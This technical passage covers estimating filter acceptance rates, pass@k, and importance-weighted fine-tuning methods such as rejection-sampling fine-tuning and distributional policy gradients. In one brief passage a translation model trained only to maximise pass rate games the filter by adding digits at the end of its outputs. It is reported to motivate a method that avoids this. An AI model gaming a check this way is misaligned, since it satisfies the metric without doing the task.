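A common shortcut pools all the outputs and applies the single-rate formula to them. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and true success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The pooled standard error was 0.025. The correct value was 0.073 for the population of tasks, because 20 attempts at one task don't count as 20 tasks, and 0.020 for the fixed set of 20 tasks, where only the attempts are random. Pooling therefore made the result look too precise for new tasks and slightly too imprecise for the original 20.

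With rates spread evenly like this, more draws per prompt soon add little. Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to two cuts the variance by a third, that four answers cut it by half, and that no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Extra draws keep helping for much longer when a filter's acceptance rate is very low. If the average rate and the standard deviation between prompts are both 0.0023, it takes about 430 draws per prompt for the noise within each prompt to fall to the level of the variance between prompts.

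The mean acceptance rate is a poor guide to the average wait for an accepted output, as with the easy and hard prompts in the break-even calculation. Two prompts with rates of 0.5 and 0.005 have a mean rate of about 0.25, which corresponds to a wait of about 4 draws, but their mean wait is 101 draws.

Estimating the mean wait from a fixed number of samples is difficult, because the estimate is infinite for any prompt with no accepted output. With 200 draws, a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.005 has no accepted output 37% of the time. Even when one output in 200 passes, the exact interval for the wait runs from 36 to 7,900 draws. A better method is to keep drawing on each prompt until a chosen number r of outputs have passed, then divide the number of draws by r. This stopping rule biases an estimate of the rate but gives an unbiased estimate of the wait. In practice it needs a cap on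 draws, and the report should give the share of prompts that reached the cap, because leaving those prompts out would remove the longest waits.

### Resampling prompts as clusters

A cluster bootstrap gives an interval for the wider population of prompts. It treats each prompt, together with all of its outputs, as one unit:

1. Draw M prompts from the evaluated set with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.
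2. Keep all n outputs of each prompt drawn, and recompute the statistic of interest.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Suppose ten prompts have 200 draws each. Five easy prompts have 100 accepted outputs each and the other five have one each, so the overall rate is 0.25. The pooled formula gives an interval of 0.23 to 0.27. In the bootstrap, the number of easy prompts in a resample mostly ranges from two to eight, which gives an interval of about 0.10 to 0.40. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what fraction of prompts in the population are easy, and 2,000 draws from only ten prompts do little to reduce it.

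For a plain average, the standard error is the standard deviation of the per-prompt rates divided by √M. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in that case, although it remains useful for statistics that lack a simple formula. The *evalci* (2026) Python library computes confidence intervals and runs significance tests directly from a table of per-item results.

Prompts can also be related to one another. The reading benchmark DROP asks many questions about each passage, so if a model misreads a passage it may miss several questions. Miller found that the standard error for DROP tripled when he treated each passage as a cluster. In such cases the bootstrap should resample whole passages.

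Few clusters make the method unreliable. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each grade-school maths problem from a template. A small Qwen model answered every problem, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the score on the full pool:

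| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Problems treated as independent | Templates resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the results were worse. With 40 tasks from two repositories, the bootstrap interval succeeded 53% of the time. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, it never succeeded, because every resample contained the same single cluster.

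Qiu's remedy takes the missing information from earlier data and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √[1 + (V − 1)ρ], where V is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation between the scores of problems that share a template. A pilot on other questions gave ρ = 0.74, so with ten problems per template the interval is 2.77 times as wide. This brought coverage on the concentrated sets to between 93% and 98%. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about small clustered samples. The standard clustered formula gave intervals that contained the true value too rarely, and only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly had the right coverage at every sample size.

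### Estimating Z from another model's outputs

If the base model rarely passes, most of its draws are wasted on failures. Outputs from another model, h, that passes more often can also be used to estimate Z. Multiplying and dividing by h(y) gives

Z = Σ a(y)b(y) = Σ h(y) × [a(y)b(y)/h(y)].

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from h. We can estimate it by drawing n outputs from h, giving each a weight of zero if it fails and a(y)/h(y) if it passes, and averaging the weights. This method, called importance sampling, requires the probability of each output under both models, and h must be able to produce every passing output that the base model can. Kim and colleagues keep a running average of these weights during training, using the current version of the trained model as h. Kruszewski and colleagues note that the method can estimate a separate Z(x) for each prompt.

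On passing outputs a(y) = Z·g(y), so each weight equals Z·g(y)/h(y). If h were identical to g, every weight would be exactly Z and one draw would be enough. In general the relative variance of the estimate is

[Σ g(y)²/h(y) − 1]/n, summed over passing outputs.

When we sample from the base model itself, h = a and the formula reduces to (1/Z − 1)/n. In the four-output example, suppose h gives A and B probability 0.05 each, C 0.60 and D 0.30. The weights are 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 for C and 0.05/0.30 = 0.167 for D, and their average is 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.167 = 0.20, which matches Z. Estimating Z with a 10% relative error takes 15 draws from h, compared with 400 from the base model.

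Now suppose that h has almost stopped producing D, with probabilities of 0.05 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.899 for C and 0.001 for D. The weight for D is then 50. About nine in ten runs of 100 draws contain no D, and their estimates are near 0.15. If D appears once, the estimate is about 0.65. The average over many runs is still 0.20, but almost no single run gives an estimate close to that.

This problem is not visible in the sample. In a run without D, every passing output has the same weight, so the calculated 95% interval is about 0.14 to 0.16, which excludes the true value. If h never produces D, the estimate converges on the wrong value, 0.15, as the number of draws grows. Nucleus sampling can cause this by setting some token probabilities to zero, so one should draw from h without truncation.

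A model prompted to pass the filter can serve as h without training, but its outputs may be distributed differently from those of g. Kim and colleagues found that Gemma-2B, when told to include "amazing", mostly put the word near the beginning, whereas its position in g was fairly even. Texts with the word near the end would therefore be rare in the prompted sample and carry large weights. Calculating the weights requires computing a(y) without the instruction and h(y) with it.

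To check for missed outputs, one can draw from the base model until some outputs pass, then calculate a(y)/h(y) for those. If some of these ratios are far larger than any weight in the sample from h, then h gives too little probability to some outputs the base model can produce. The check takes an average of 1/Z draws per accepted output, but a few dozen accepted outputs can reveal a serious gap. The check will still miss outputs that are rare under both models.

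### At least one pass in k draws

For difficult problems, developers often draw several outputs for each prompt and need only one to pass. If a prompt's acceptance rate is p, the chance that k independent draws all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one pass, called pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The score for a set of prompts is the average of these values. With k = 1, it is the mean acceptance rate. For large k, it is often called coverage, because it approaches the share of prompts that the model can solve at all. Kruszewski and colleagues measure coverage with k = 256.

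Pass@k has to be calculated for each prompt and then averaged. The two prompts with acceptance rates of 0.5 and 0.005 have pass@10 values of 0.999 and 0.049, which average 0.52. Putting their mean rate of 0.2525 into the formula gives 0.95. Using the mean rate never gives too low a result, because pass@k rises more slowly as the acceptance rate increases.

The true p is unknown, and simply replacing it with c/n gives a result that is too low on average. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) credits the standard unbiased estimator to the work that introduced the HumanEval benchmark. For a prompt with c accepted outputs among n draws,

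estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k draws that contain only failures. Any particular group of k draws fails completely with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the average over all groups has that expected value too. For example, if one output in ten passes, exactly half of all groups of five contain it, and the estimate of pass@5 is 0.50. Putting p = 0.1 into the formula would give 0.41.

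The n draws must be independent outputs for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises setting n to the number of test cases run on a single program. That measures how many tests one program passes rather than how often new attempts succeed.

The estimator needs at least k draws per prompt, and more draws reduce its variance. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the largest possible sampling error and recommends drawing two to four times k. That recommendation addresses noise on a fixed benchmark, but an interval for a wider population must also account for differences between prompts. This correction is harder for pass@k than for the mean rate. When Qiu applied the widening formula to pass@16, intervals for the more concentrated sets contained the true value only 76% to 85% of the time.

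If none of a prompt's n outputs pass, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to n. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the estimated standard error is also zero, even though the true rate may not be. The difference between a zero rate and a small one matters when predicting pass@k for k larger than n. With ten draws, a prompt with a rate of 0.001 yields no accepted output 99% of the time, so it looks the same as a prompt the model can never solve. Yet its pass@1000 is 63%, while the unsolvable prompt's is zero. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions about how rates vary across prompts, a fixed number of draws per prompt usually leaves a range of possible values for pass@k when k exceeds that number.

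## Fine-tuning on accepted outputs

Rejection sampling from the base model already gives exact draws from g. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning saves those draws and trains the model to imitate them:

1. Draw outputs from the base model at temperature 1, without truncation.
2. Run the filter on each output and discard the failures.
3. Set aside about a tenth of the accepted outputs for checking.
4. Train a copy of the base model on the rest, adjusting it to reduce the average of −log a′(y).

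The loss in the last step is cross-entropy, which developers also use for ordinary supervised training. Since log a′(y) is a sum over tokens, any standard training program can compute it. The method does not require the value of a(y) or Z.

### Why this lowers the forward KL

The accepted outputs follow g, so as their number grows the average loss approaches −Σ g(y) log a′(y). Expanding the logarithm in the forward KL gives

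KL(g‖a′) = −Σ g(y) log a′(y) − H(g), where H(g) = −Σ g(y) log g(y).

Training can't change H(g), the entropy of g, so any reduction in cross-entropy reduces forward KL by the same amount. In the four-output example, H(g) is 0.56 nats and the base model's cross-entropy is 2.17. The difference, 1.61, is the forward KL and equals −log Z. A perfectly trained model would have a loss of 0.56 rather than zero.

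H(g) is usually unknown for real text, so a single loss value doesn't show how far the model is from g. But the forward KL starts at −log Z, and during training it falls by as much as the loss on held-out outputs. For the "amazing" filter it starts at 6.07 nats, so if the held-out loss falls by 4 nats per text, about 2 nats remain. Training programs usually report loss per token, and multiplying that by the text's length in tokens gives the loss per text.

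### Few examples from many draws

Kruszewski and colleagues name two limits of the method: the filter may reject many of the base model's outputs, and the model can overfit the few that remain. With the "amazing" filter, the acceptance rate is 0.0023, so 800,000 samples (24 million tokens) yield about 1,840 training examples (55,000 tokens). This rate doesn't rise as the trained model improves, because the samples still come from the base model.

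Minimizing the loss on a finite set leads to overfitting, because the loss is lowest when the model produces exactly the outputs in the set, in the same proportions. In the four-output example, 25 draws yield five accepted outputs on average, and a set of five accepted outputs has a 24% chance of containing no D. A model that fitted such a set perfectly would never produce D, so its forward KL would be infinite.

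With real text, nearly every accepted output is unique. A model that memorised 1,840 texts and produced each with equal probability would have a training loss of log 1,840, or 7.5 nats per text. If g has 2 nats of entropy per token, H(g) is 60 nats for a 30-token text, so a training loss of 7.5 would indicate memorisation rather than closeness to g. The held-out loss would rise as the model memorised the texts, and training should stop before that rise.

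Kim and colleagues found that this method levelled off in both of their experiments, while DPG continued to improve. They attribute the plateau partly to the growing gap between the trained model and the base model that supplies its data. But accepted base-model outputs follow g however a′ changes, so the gap doesn't bias the objective. They also mention the shortage of examples, which seems a simpler explanation.

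### Sampling from the latest model

One remedy is to train once, sample from the improved model, and train again. Suppose the first 400,000 draws for "amazing" yield 920 examples, and training on them raises the acceptance rate to 0.05. The next 400,000 draws then yield 20,000 examples.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this loop to teach GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to reason in steps. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each problem. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned on it, and repeated the process with the new model. After 16 rounds, the model added numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy. The original model, prompted with worked examples, got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. Later researchers often call such loops expert iteration.

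The second round no longer trains toward g. Its examples come from a′, so its target is the filtered trained model,

g′(y) = a′(y)b(y)/AR(a′).

The ratio between C and D in this target is a′(C)/a′(D), and the base model's ratio no longer appears. This wouldn't matter if the first round had reached g exactly, because filtering g gives g again. But filtering leaves any distribution unchanged if its outputs always pass, even one that only outputs C, so every such distribution is a fixed point of the loop. Once a round has reduced the share of D, later rounds use the reduced share as their target, and nothing in the procedure restores it.

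Chance alone can reduce variety. Suppose 75% of the passing outputs for a prompt are C and 25% are D, and after each round the model exactly reproduces the proportions in its m accepted outputs. The probability that two passing outputs differ starts at 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. On average, it is multiplied by 1 − 1/m each round, as genetic variety is in a small population. After five rounds it averages 0.36 if m is 100, but 0.12 if m is 5. Real models also learn from other prompts, so these figures are only a rough guide.

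Sampling settings can do more damage because their effect compounds over rounds. If C and D are single tokens, sampling at temperature 0.7 raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power 1/0.7. The model learns this sharper ratio in training, and the next round sharpens it again. Even with unlimited samples and perfect training, D's share of passing outputs would fall from 25% to 17% after one round, 4% after three and 0.14% after five. STaR takes only the most likely token at each step, so even its first round doesn't train on draws from g.

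Zelikman and colleagues restart training from the original weights in every round to avoid overfitting. Restarting may limit how far the model moves, although the target stays the same because the examples still come from the latest model. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes expert iteration on a small model with the same kind of restart. The model shifted toward a single answer format more slowly than under PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and scored lower. *Echo Chamber* hypothesizes that the slower shift could help preserve diversity.

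Another option is to train on the accepted outputs from every round so far, as in *Aviary* (2024), a project on language agents for scientific tasks. The target is then a mixture of the filtered models from all those rounds. Outputs that the latest model no longer produces stay in the training data, though their share shrinks as later, more successful rounds add more examples.

### Weighting samples back to the base model

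Importance sampling can correct the target as well as estimate Z. Each accepted output gets the weight a(y)/a′(y), where a′ is the model that produced it. Call the next model a″. Its average weighted loss is

Σ a′(y)b(y) × [a(y)/a′(y)] × [−log a″(y)] = −Z Σ g(y) log a″(y).

The probabilities under a′ cancel, which leaves the cross-entropy to g multiplied by a constant. Suppose a′ has drifted to 0.90 for C and 0.05 for D. The weights are then 0.15/0.90 = 1/6 for C and 0.05/0.05 = 1 for D. On average, 100 draws contain 90 Cs, with a total weight of 15, and 5 Ds, with a total weight of 5, which restores the three-to-one ratio of C to D.

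Weighting increases variance. A standard measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each output. Here it is 53, so the 95 weighted outputs give about as much precision as 53 draws from g. As with estimates of Z, weighting can't recover an output that never appears.

The variance grows rapidly with length, because the weight of a text is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a small difference between models. If their sum is roughly normal, the effective sample size is about 74% of the number of accepted outputs for texts of 30 tokens, and about 1/22,000 of that number for texts of 1,000 tokens.

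Capping the weights limits the variance but brings back some of the drift, because the cap affects the outputs that a′ most underrepresents. Kruszewski and colleagues use a cap of 10 in a related method, which was unstable without a cap at the settings that preserve the most diversity. DPG applies this kind of weight continuously during training, so the model that supplies the samples stays close to the one being updated.

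### Prompts with unequal pass rates

Kruszewski and colleagues derive the link to forward KL for one prompt at a time, and drop the factor 1/Z(x) because it is constant for that prompt. But Z(x) differs between prompts, so pooling all accepted outputs weights each prompt's forward KL by Z(x), as in the earlier example with 39 easy answers for each hard one.

A model flexible enough to match g(y|x) on every prompt would still do so, since every prompt with any passing outputs has some weight. A real model has limited capacity and training time, so it mostly improves on prompts that needed little improvement. Repeating the process can widen the gap, because prompts whose pass rates rise supply even more examples in the next round. The weights a(y|x)/a′(y|x) stop this feedback, but removing the original imbalance also requires dividing by Z(x).

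A cap on the number of examples per prompt is simpler. The table shows its effect on the earlier easy and hard prompts, with Z = 0.39 and Z = 0.01, after 64 draws on each:

| Rule | Examples from the easy prompt | Examples from the hard prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 25 | 0.64 | 39 |
| At most four | 4 | 0.64 | 6 |
| At most one | 1 | 0.47 | 2 |

With a cap of one accepted output per prompt, the hard prompt is still underrepresented because there is a 53% chance that none of its outputs are accepted. Dividing each accepted output's weight by the number accepted for its prompt gives the same balance without discarding any.

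A capped set still follows g(y|x) if the program chooses the examples at random, but other selection rules change the target. *EvolveSearch* (2025), which trains a web-search agent, keeps the attempt with the most tool use for each query, which favours long searches. *Echo Chamber* removes duplicates, which pushes the target toward giving each distinct answer equal weight when the same short answers recur, but hardly matters for long texts that never repeat.

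Caps and weights don't help when a prompt has no accepted outputs. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop eventually stopped solving new problems for this reason. They addressed this by showing the model the correct answer, having it write reasoning that led there, and training on that reasoning as if the model had seen no hint. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications for programs, lets the model repair failed attempts over several tries. In one round, only 685 of 2,268 accepted attempts had passed on the first try. Hints and repairs supply examples for hard prompts, but these examples follow a different distribution from g(y|x) because the model wrote them using information that isn't in the original prompt.

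### Experiments on repeated filtering

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) tested the loop with an exact filter. Strozzi gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a date, and the model had to write a short program that also worked on hidden examples. Strozzi retrained the model twice, each time only on the passing programs that the latest version had written for new tasks.

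Before retraining, the model solved 46.7% of the easy tasks when given eight attempts at each. In the run that Strozzi analysed most closely, this share rose by 6.4 percentage points after the first retraining and 2.3 after the second. On a harder set, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9 points. In all four training runs, the trained model solved more tasks than the base model with 8 attempts but fewer with 64. A model that matched g on every task would never solve fewer tasks than the base model given the same number of attempts, so training must have lowered the pass rate on some tasks that the base model solves occasionally.

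The number of distinct passing programs per solved task nevertheless rose from 2.79 to 4.05. This is weak evidence of greater variety, because a model that passes more often has more passing programs to count. Comparing equal numbers of passing programs from each model would have removed that effect. Strozzi also says that four runs are too few for a firm estimate.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, ran five rounds on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each round, another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 problems. One filter checked only the final answer, and a stricter one also checked the arithmetic and consistency of the steps. The last four columns show accuracy on separate test problems:

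| Filter | Solutions kept in round 1 | Before training | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one random solution per problem | 7,473 | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Correct answer | 46,836 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Correct answer and sound steps | 30,983 | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

The slight fall from 86.6% to 85.8% could be noise, since there were only 1,319 test problems. The advantage of the stricter filter is too large to be noise. Self-BLEU, a measure of word overlap between solutions to the same problem, doubled from 0.32 to 0.64 in the unfiltered run, so a filter can't have caused that narrowing. Zhang sampled at temperature 0.7 with nucleus sampling at 0.9, so compounding like that described above is a plausible cause, though the experiment didn't vary these settings.

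In other experiments, too, most of the benefit came early. In *OptProver* (2026), which trains a model to write formal proofs, the first round brought the largest gain and later rounds added progressively less. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), a single model trained repeatedly on its own outputs performed best after one round and then got worse, and its answers to competition maths problems became much less diverse.

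Coverage can also grow. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports one round of expert iteration on theorems from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. The share of theorems proved within 16 attempts rose from 30.0% to 40.3%, and the share proved within about 4,000 from 55.6% to 58.6%. The new training proofs were for theorems that had none in the original training data, and the model had about 1,000 attempts at each. With that many attempts, the training data can include hard theorems that eight attempts would usually miss, which may explain why coverage grew here and shrank in Strozzi's runs.

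## Distributional policy gradients

Distributional policy gradient (DPG) draws its training examples from the current model instead of the base model, and weights each example so that the target remains g. As training raises the acceptance rate, each batch contains more passing outputs to learn from. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) introduced the method in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* for targets that have a formula for the relative probability of every text, such as a(y)b(y), but no sampler.

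### Deriving the update

Training needs the gradient of the forward KL, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases it fastest. Since H(g) is constant,

∇KL(g‖a′) = −Σ g(y) ∇log a′(y),

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. The sum is an average over outputs drawn from g, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning estimates it from the base model's accepted outputs. DPG multiplies and divides by a′(y) instead:

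∇KL(g‖a′) = −Σ a′(y) w(y) ∇log a′(y), where w(y) = g(y)/a′(y) = a(y)b(y)/[Z·a′(y)].

This is a weighted average over outputs drawn from the current model. Failing outputs have weight zero. A passing output has a weight above 1 if the model produces it less often than g does, and below 1 if the model produces it more often.

To reduce the forward KL, the program raises the log probability of each sampled output in proportion to its weight. Supervised training software can do this with the loss −w(y) log a′(y), as long as it doesn't differentiate w(y). Every token of an output gets the same weight.

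The name comes from policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning, where "policy" means the model in training. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, uses the same update with a reward in place of w(y). Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, explain that DPG nevertheless does not maximise the average of w(y). It couldn't, because that average is Σ g(y) = 1 for any model that can produce everything g produces.

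### The algorithm

For a single target, the procedure is as follows:

1. Copy the base model to make a′, and keep the original in memory.
2. Draw an output y from a′ at temperature 1, without truncation.
3. Run the filter on y. If y fails, set v = 0. If it passes, compute its probability under both models and set v = a(y)/a′(y).
4. Update the running estimate of Z, which is the average of v over all draws so far.
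5. Set the weight w to v divided by that estimate.
6. Change the parameters by η × w × ∇log a′(y), where η is the learning rate.
7. Return to step 2 until the sampling budget runs out.

This is Kim and colleagues' algorithm without their warm start. In practice, a program averages the update over a large batch. For the "amazing" filter, they tried batches of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 draws, so a budget of 800,000 draws allowed 80 to 400 updates.

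Step 4 is the importance-sampling estimate described earlier, with the current model as h. Z depends only on the base model and the filter, so one average can include samples from every stage of training. An error in the estimate scales all the weights equally, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate. Khalifa and colleagues therefore leave Z out of the update and use it only to estimate divergences.

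The denominator in step 3 must be the probability with which the program actually drew y. If the program samples at a lower temperature but computes a′(y) at temperature 1, the weights are wrong and training moves toward a different target.

### The update on four outputs

The four-output example shows what the weights do. Suppose that each output is a single token with its own logit. Drawing y with weight w raises y's logit by w(1 − a′(y)) and lowers the logit of every other output k by w·a′(k), before multiplying by the learning rate. Averaged over all draws, the change to the logit of output k is

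g(k) − a′(k).

At the start, a′ equals a, so every accepted output has weight 1/Z = 5. The average changes are −0.50 for A, −0.30 for B, +0.60 for C and +0.20 for D. Plain reward maximisation gives accepted outputs a weight of 1, so at this point its changes are in the same direction and one-fifth as large.

Now suppose the model has drifted to 0.98 for C and 0.01 for D, with 0.01 left for rejected outputs:

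| Output | a′ | DPG weight | Change under DPG | Change under reward maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.98 | 0.77 | −0.23 | +0.0098 |
| D | 0.01 | 25 | +0.24 | +0.0001 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.0099 |

Reward maximisation still pushes up the probability of C, about a hundred times as strongly as that of D, because C accounts for nearly all the accepted outputs sampled. DPG moves probability from C back to D.

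C's logit falls only because of draws of D, so the correction depends on an output that appears once in a hundred draws. No weight is negative, so drawing C raises C's logit. Drawing D raises D's logit and lowers the others, and D has a weight of 25. Averaged over all draws, draws of C raise C's logit by 0.015 and draws of D lower it by 0.245.

### How unstable weights reveal themselves

With batches of 100 draws from the drifted model, the update depends heavily on how many times D appears. The table assumes that each batch contains one rejected output:

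| Draws of D | Chance | Average weight | Effective sample size | Change to C | Change to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.76 | 99 | +0.015 | −0.008 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.00 | 15 | −0.23 | +0.24 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.24 | 12 | −0.48 | +0.49 |

More than a third of the updates go slightly in the wrong direction, and the others make a large correction. The average update over many batches is right, but with a high learning rate the model can overshoot after a batch with two or three draws of D.

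The effective sample size, used earlier for reweighted examples, shows this dependence on a few draws. At the start of training it is about 20 for 100 draws, since about 20 outputs pass and all have equal weights. After the drift, 99 of the 100 draws pass the filter, but in a batch with one D the effective sample size is only 15, because that output carries a quarter of the total weight. The model would seem to have nearly finished training if we looked only at the acceptance rate.

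In large batches, the effective sample size as a share of all draws approaches 1 divided by the average of w² over draws from a′, which is at most e^(−KL(g‖a′)). Before training, this bound equals Z, which is 0.0023 for the "amazing" filter. The bound rises as the model approaches g, but training that raises the acceptance rate without reducing the forward KL does not raise it.

The effective sample size can be high even when the update is wrong. In batches that contain no D, it is 99 because every weight is the same. Large swings in effective sample size from one batch to the next are a better warning sign of instability. The average weight should also stay near 1, and one output should not regularly account for a large share of the total weight.

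The estimate of Z is another check, because the true value can't change during training. If the estimate drifts downward, the model has stopped producing some of the outputs in g, such as D. An average over the whole run responds slowly, so it helps to record the estimate for each batch too.

Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduce the noise without the bias that capped weights introduce, but they require more samples for the same progress.

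### A separate sampling model

Parshakova and colleagues first sampled from the model they were updating and had trouble getting training to converge. They suspected this was partly because the sampling distribution kept changing, so they sampled instead from a separate model, q, which stays fixed for a while. The weight becomes g(y)/q(y), and the average update is still the gradient of the forward KL, because importance sampling works with any sampler that can produce all of g's outputs.

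The program copies a′ into q only when a′ has become better. Parshakova and colleagues judged this on a validation set of real sequences. Someone training toward a filter usually has no such set, so Khalifa and colleagues estimate KL(g‖a′) and KL(g‖q) from the training draws and replace q when the first is smaller. Both estimates use the same draws and the same Z, so the comparison comes down to whether

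Σ [a(y)b(y)/q(y)] × log[a′(y)/q(y)]

is positive when summed over draws from q. In words, the program replaces q if a′ gives more probability, on a weighted average, to passing outputs. The test favours a′ somewhat, since the program has just trained a′ on the same outputs.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with filters for "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which appeared in roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 texts. They ran each filter with three random seeds for 10,000 updates. Training converged much faster when they updated q than when they left it fixed at the base model, and the advantage was larger for rarer words. A version that used total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) to decide whether to replace q did about as well as the one that used KL.

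When q is fixed at the base model, every accepted output has weight 1/Z. The fixed version is then rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fresh draws, so the test also directly compares DPG with that method. The result supports the main argument for DPG, that sampling from an improving model matters most when the filter rarely accepts the base model's outputs.

A separate sampler requires memory for a third model, and its draws grow out of date between replacements. It also isn't always necessary, since Kim and colleagues sampled directly from the model they were updating and training improved steadily. This may have worked because they used batches of thousands of draws, but they did not run a comparison that would show whether batch size was the reason.

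### Subtracting a baseline

In plain DPG, an output that the model already produces too often still has a positive weight, and failing outputs contribute nothing. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues borrow a remedy from reinforcement learning and subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every weight. They choose the average weight. In the notation used here the average is 1, so the update becomes

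(w(y) − 1) ∇log a′(y).

This subtraction leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇log a′(y) over draws from a′ is zero, and so is any multiple of it. When the draws come from a separate model q, the term to subtract is a′(y)/q(y).

In the drifted example, the adjusted weights are −0.23 for C, +24 for D and −1 for a rejected output. Each draw of C now lowers C's probability, which is correct because C is too common. In a batch with 99 Cs and one rejected output, the plain update lowers D's logit by 0.008, while the adjusted update raises it by 0.002. The adjusted update therefore provides some signal that C is too frequent even when D doesn't appear.

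How much noise the baseline removes depends on the stage of training. At the start of the four-output example, it cuts the variance of the update to C's logit by 40%. In the drifted model, it cuts that variance by only 8%, because most of the noise comes from the weight of 25, which subtracting 1 barely changes. When the model matches g exactly, every weight is 1, so the adjusted update is zero for every draw, while the plain update still moves the parameters at random. If outputs pass the filter as rarely as they do for "amazing", accepted outputs start with weights of about 435, so the baseline should provide most of its benefit later in training.

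The baseline also adds computation. Plain DPG computes gradients only for accepted outputs, which may be two in a thousand at the start. With a baseline, failing outputs have an adjusted weight of −1, so the program has to compute their gradients as well.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues tested the baseline on ten tasks with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Six tasks used filters: the words "amazing" and "WikiLeaks", lists of words about politics and science, and classifiers for positive and negative sentiment. The other four required certain proportions in the outputs, and two of these also used a filter. Averaged over the six filter tasks, the baseline brought the model closer to both g and the base model, with a slightly higher acceptance rate and smoother training curves.

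The baseline's benefit was clearest with small batches. On the "amazing" filter, training with the baseline reached an acceptance rate of 0.5 after one million draws with batches of 256, and after four million with batches of 2,048. Without the baseline, training with batches of 256 never reached 0.5. For a developer who can draw only a limited number of samples, reaching that rate in fewer draws matters more than the small gain in final acceptance rate.

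### A separate Z for each prompt

With many prompts, dividing every weight by one shared Z would bring back the imbalance between easy and hard prompts that affects rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Korbak and colleagues correct for this in conditional DPG. For each batch, the program picks a set of prompts and draws M outputs for each. It estimates each prompt's Z(x) as the average of a(y|x)b(y,x)/a′(y|x) over its M outputs, then divides the prompt's weights by that estimate. It adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when no outputs pass.

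Leaving that constant aside, the weights for a prompt now add up to M whenever at least one output passes. Before the model changes, this is equivalent to dividing each example's weight by the number of outputs accepted for its prompt, as in the remedy for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Because of this fixed total, no output can have a weight above M.

The estimate of Z(x) is rough when M is small. If only one output passes, its weight is M regardless of the ratio between its probabilities under the two models, so the weight doesn't indicate whether the model produces that output too often or too rarely. Early in training, a hard prompt often has no accepted outputs in a batch, so it contributes nothing to those updates.

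Korbak and colleagues tested conditional DPG on the filter that requires translations to turn number words into digits. They trained T5-small, a Google model, using 5,000 English sentences to translate into French and no human translations. The pass rate rose from 0.6% to about 70%, and the average forward KL fell by almost half. The same procedure with one shared Z did much worse on both measures.

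A model trained only to maximise the pass rate learned to add all the digits at the end of each translation. This satisfied the filter but sharply reduced BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With conditional DPG, BLEU hardly fell, even though the filter still accepts translations with the digits added at the end. The base model rarely ends a translation with stray digits, so such outputs have low probability under g and get small weights if the model starts to produce them too often.

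The method also worked on summaries of news articles. The filter required at least four named entities, such as people or places, and rejected any summary with an entity not found in the article. Training increased both the number of correct entities and the summaries' overlap with human-written ones.

### Starting from a better model

None of these refinements helps much when almost no outputs pass the filter. With the "amazing" filter, a batch of 2,000 draws contains 4.6 accepted outputs on average. With the "amusing" filter, almost 90% of batches would contain none.

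Kim and colleagues address this with a warm start. They draw 10,000 outputs from the base model with an instruction such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'", keep those that pass, and fine-tune a copy of the model on them. DPG then starts from this copy and samples without the instruction. In their experiments, DPG reduced the forward KL faster with the warm start than without it.

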